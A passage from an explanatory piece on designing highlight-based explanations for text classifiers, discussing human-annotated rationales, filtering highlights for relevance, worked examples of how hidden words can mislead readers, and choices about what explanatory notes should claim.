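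The fake-review results suggest that patterns people can describe may miss much of the useful information. Qu and colleagues report that the word-counting classifier reached an average F1 of 0.88 on the Chicago reviews, while the four language models reached only 0.41 to 0.66 with the nine readable patterns. The language models had no training on these reviews, so the readable patterns explain only part of the gap.

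The alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate component to imitate the human marks. UltraBERT-JEV, described earlier, partly works this way. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but the highlights may no longer show what the classifier relied on. If the classifier labels a film "crime" because of the word "agent", the separate component may highlight a more sensible sentence about a theft and make the mistake harder to notice.

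Either version requires a lot of human work. Marking 1,000 abstracts for each of the twelve medical topics in the 2023 study, at two minutes per abstract, would take 400 hours. Having three people mark each abstract, to see where they disagree, would take 1,200 hours.

### Showing only what readers find relevant

An easier method is to compute the highlights as usual but show only those that readers are likely to find relevant. The designer could ask each user which kinds of evidence matter to them, survey a panel of similar people, or use a language model as the 2024 study did. The classifier doesn't change, and every highlight shown still marks text it used. Some participants in the study by Naveed and colleagues asked for more selective highlighting of roughly this kind.

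The filter can hide the words that most influenced the decision. Suppose a classifier for car accessories has an intercept of 0 and finds three influential words in a review, "fit" (−1.2), "disappointed" (−0.3) and "sturdy" (+0.4). The total is −1.1, so it labels the review negative with 75% confidence. If the filter hides "fit" because it puzzles people, the remaining highlights are still accurate, but they add up to +0.1, which favours the opposite label. A reader who used them to check the decision would reasonably conclude that it was wrong.

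The filter may do more harm when the label is wrong, because it can hide the best clue to the mistake. Highlights in the film study helped mainly by exposing errors, as when they marked a sentence mentioning an insurance agent in a supposed crime film. A filter that removed sentences irrelevant to crime would have hidden that sentence. The participants in the hotel study who compared the patterns with their own judgement also needed to see patterns they disagreed with.

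A system could reduce this problem by stating how much it has left out. In the car accessory example, the visible words account for 0.7 of the total absolute weight of 1.9, so the interface could report that it is showing 37% of the evidence. It could also let users click a button to see the hidden words, though people often don't click such buttons.

### Choices for a designer

The designer first has to decide whether a puzzling cue deserves an explanation. If removing the cue doesn't make the classifier less accurate on new documents, the cue is probably an accident of the training data, and the designer should remove it instead of finding a reason for it. If accuracy falls, the cue carries real information, at least for documents like those in the test.

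The kind of classifier determines how much people can check the notes for cues that stay. A logistic regression gives a word the same weight everywhere, so a team can write the notes in advance and have people review them. Twelve topics with 200 influential words each would need at most 2,400 notes. If only one in five words is puzzling, that leaves 480 notes, which would take 40 hours at five minutes each. In a neural network, a word's influence changes with its context, so the system would have to generate many of the notes on the spot, and nobody could read them all first.

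Designers also have to decide what a note should claim. "This review is negative because the part didn't fit" is short and clear, but it makes a claim about the review that may be false. A more careful note would be "The classifier counts 'fit' as a negative sign. In past reviews, buyers mostly used it when a part didn't fit. Check whether that is true here." This takes longer to read, and people in a hurry may skip it. But it separates what the classifier did from the likely reason, so a reader who finds that the part did fit has grounds to reject the label.

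A busy interface can't explain every highlighted sentence. It could limit notes to influential cues that are likely to puzzle readers. None of these studies tested such notes on highlighted sentences in medical abstracts, so a team would have to run its own test of highlights with and without them. The test should include enough wrong labels to show whether the notes help readers catch mistakes or lead them to accept more.
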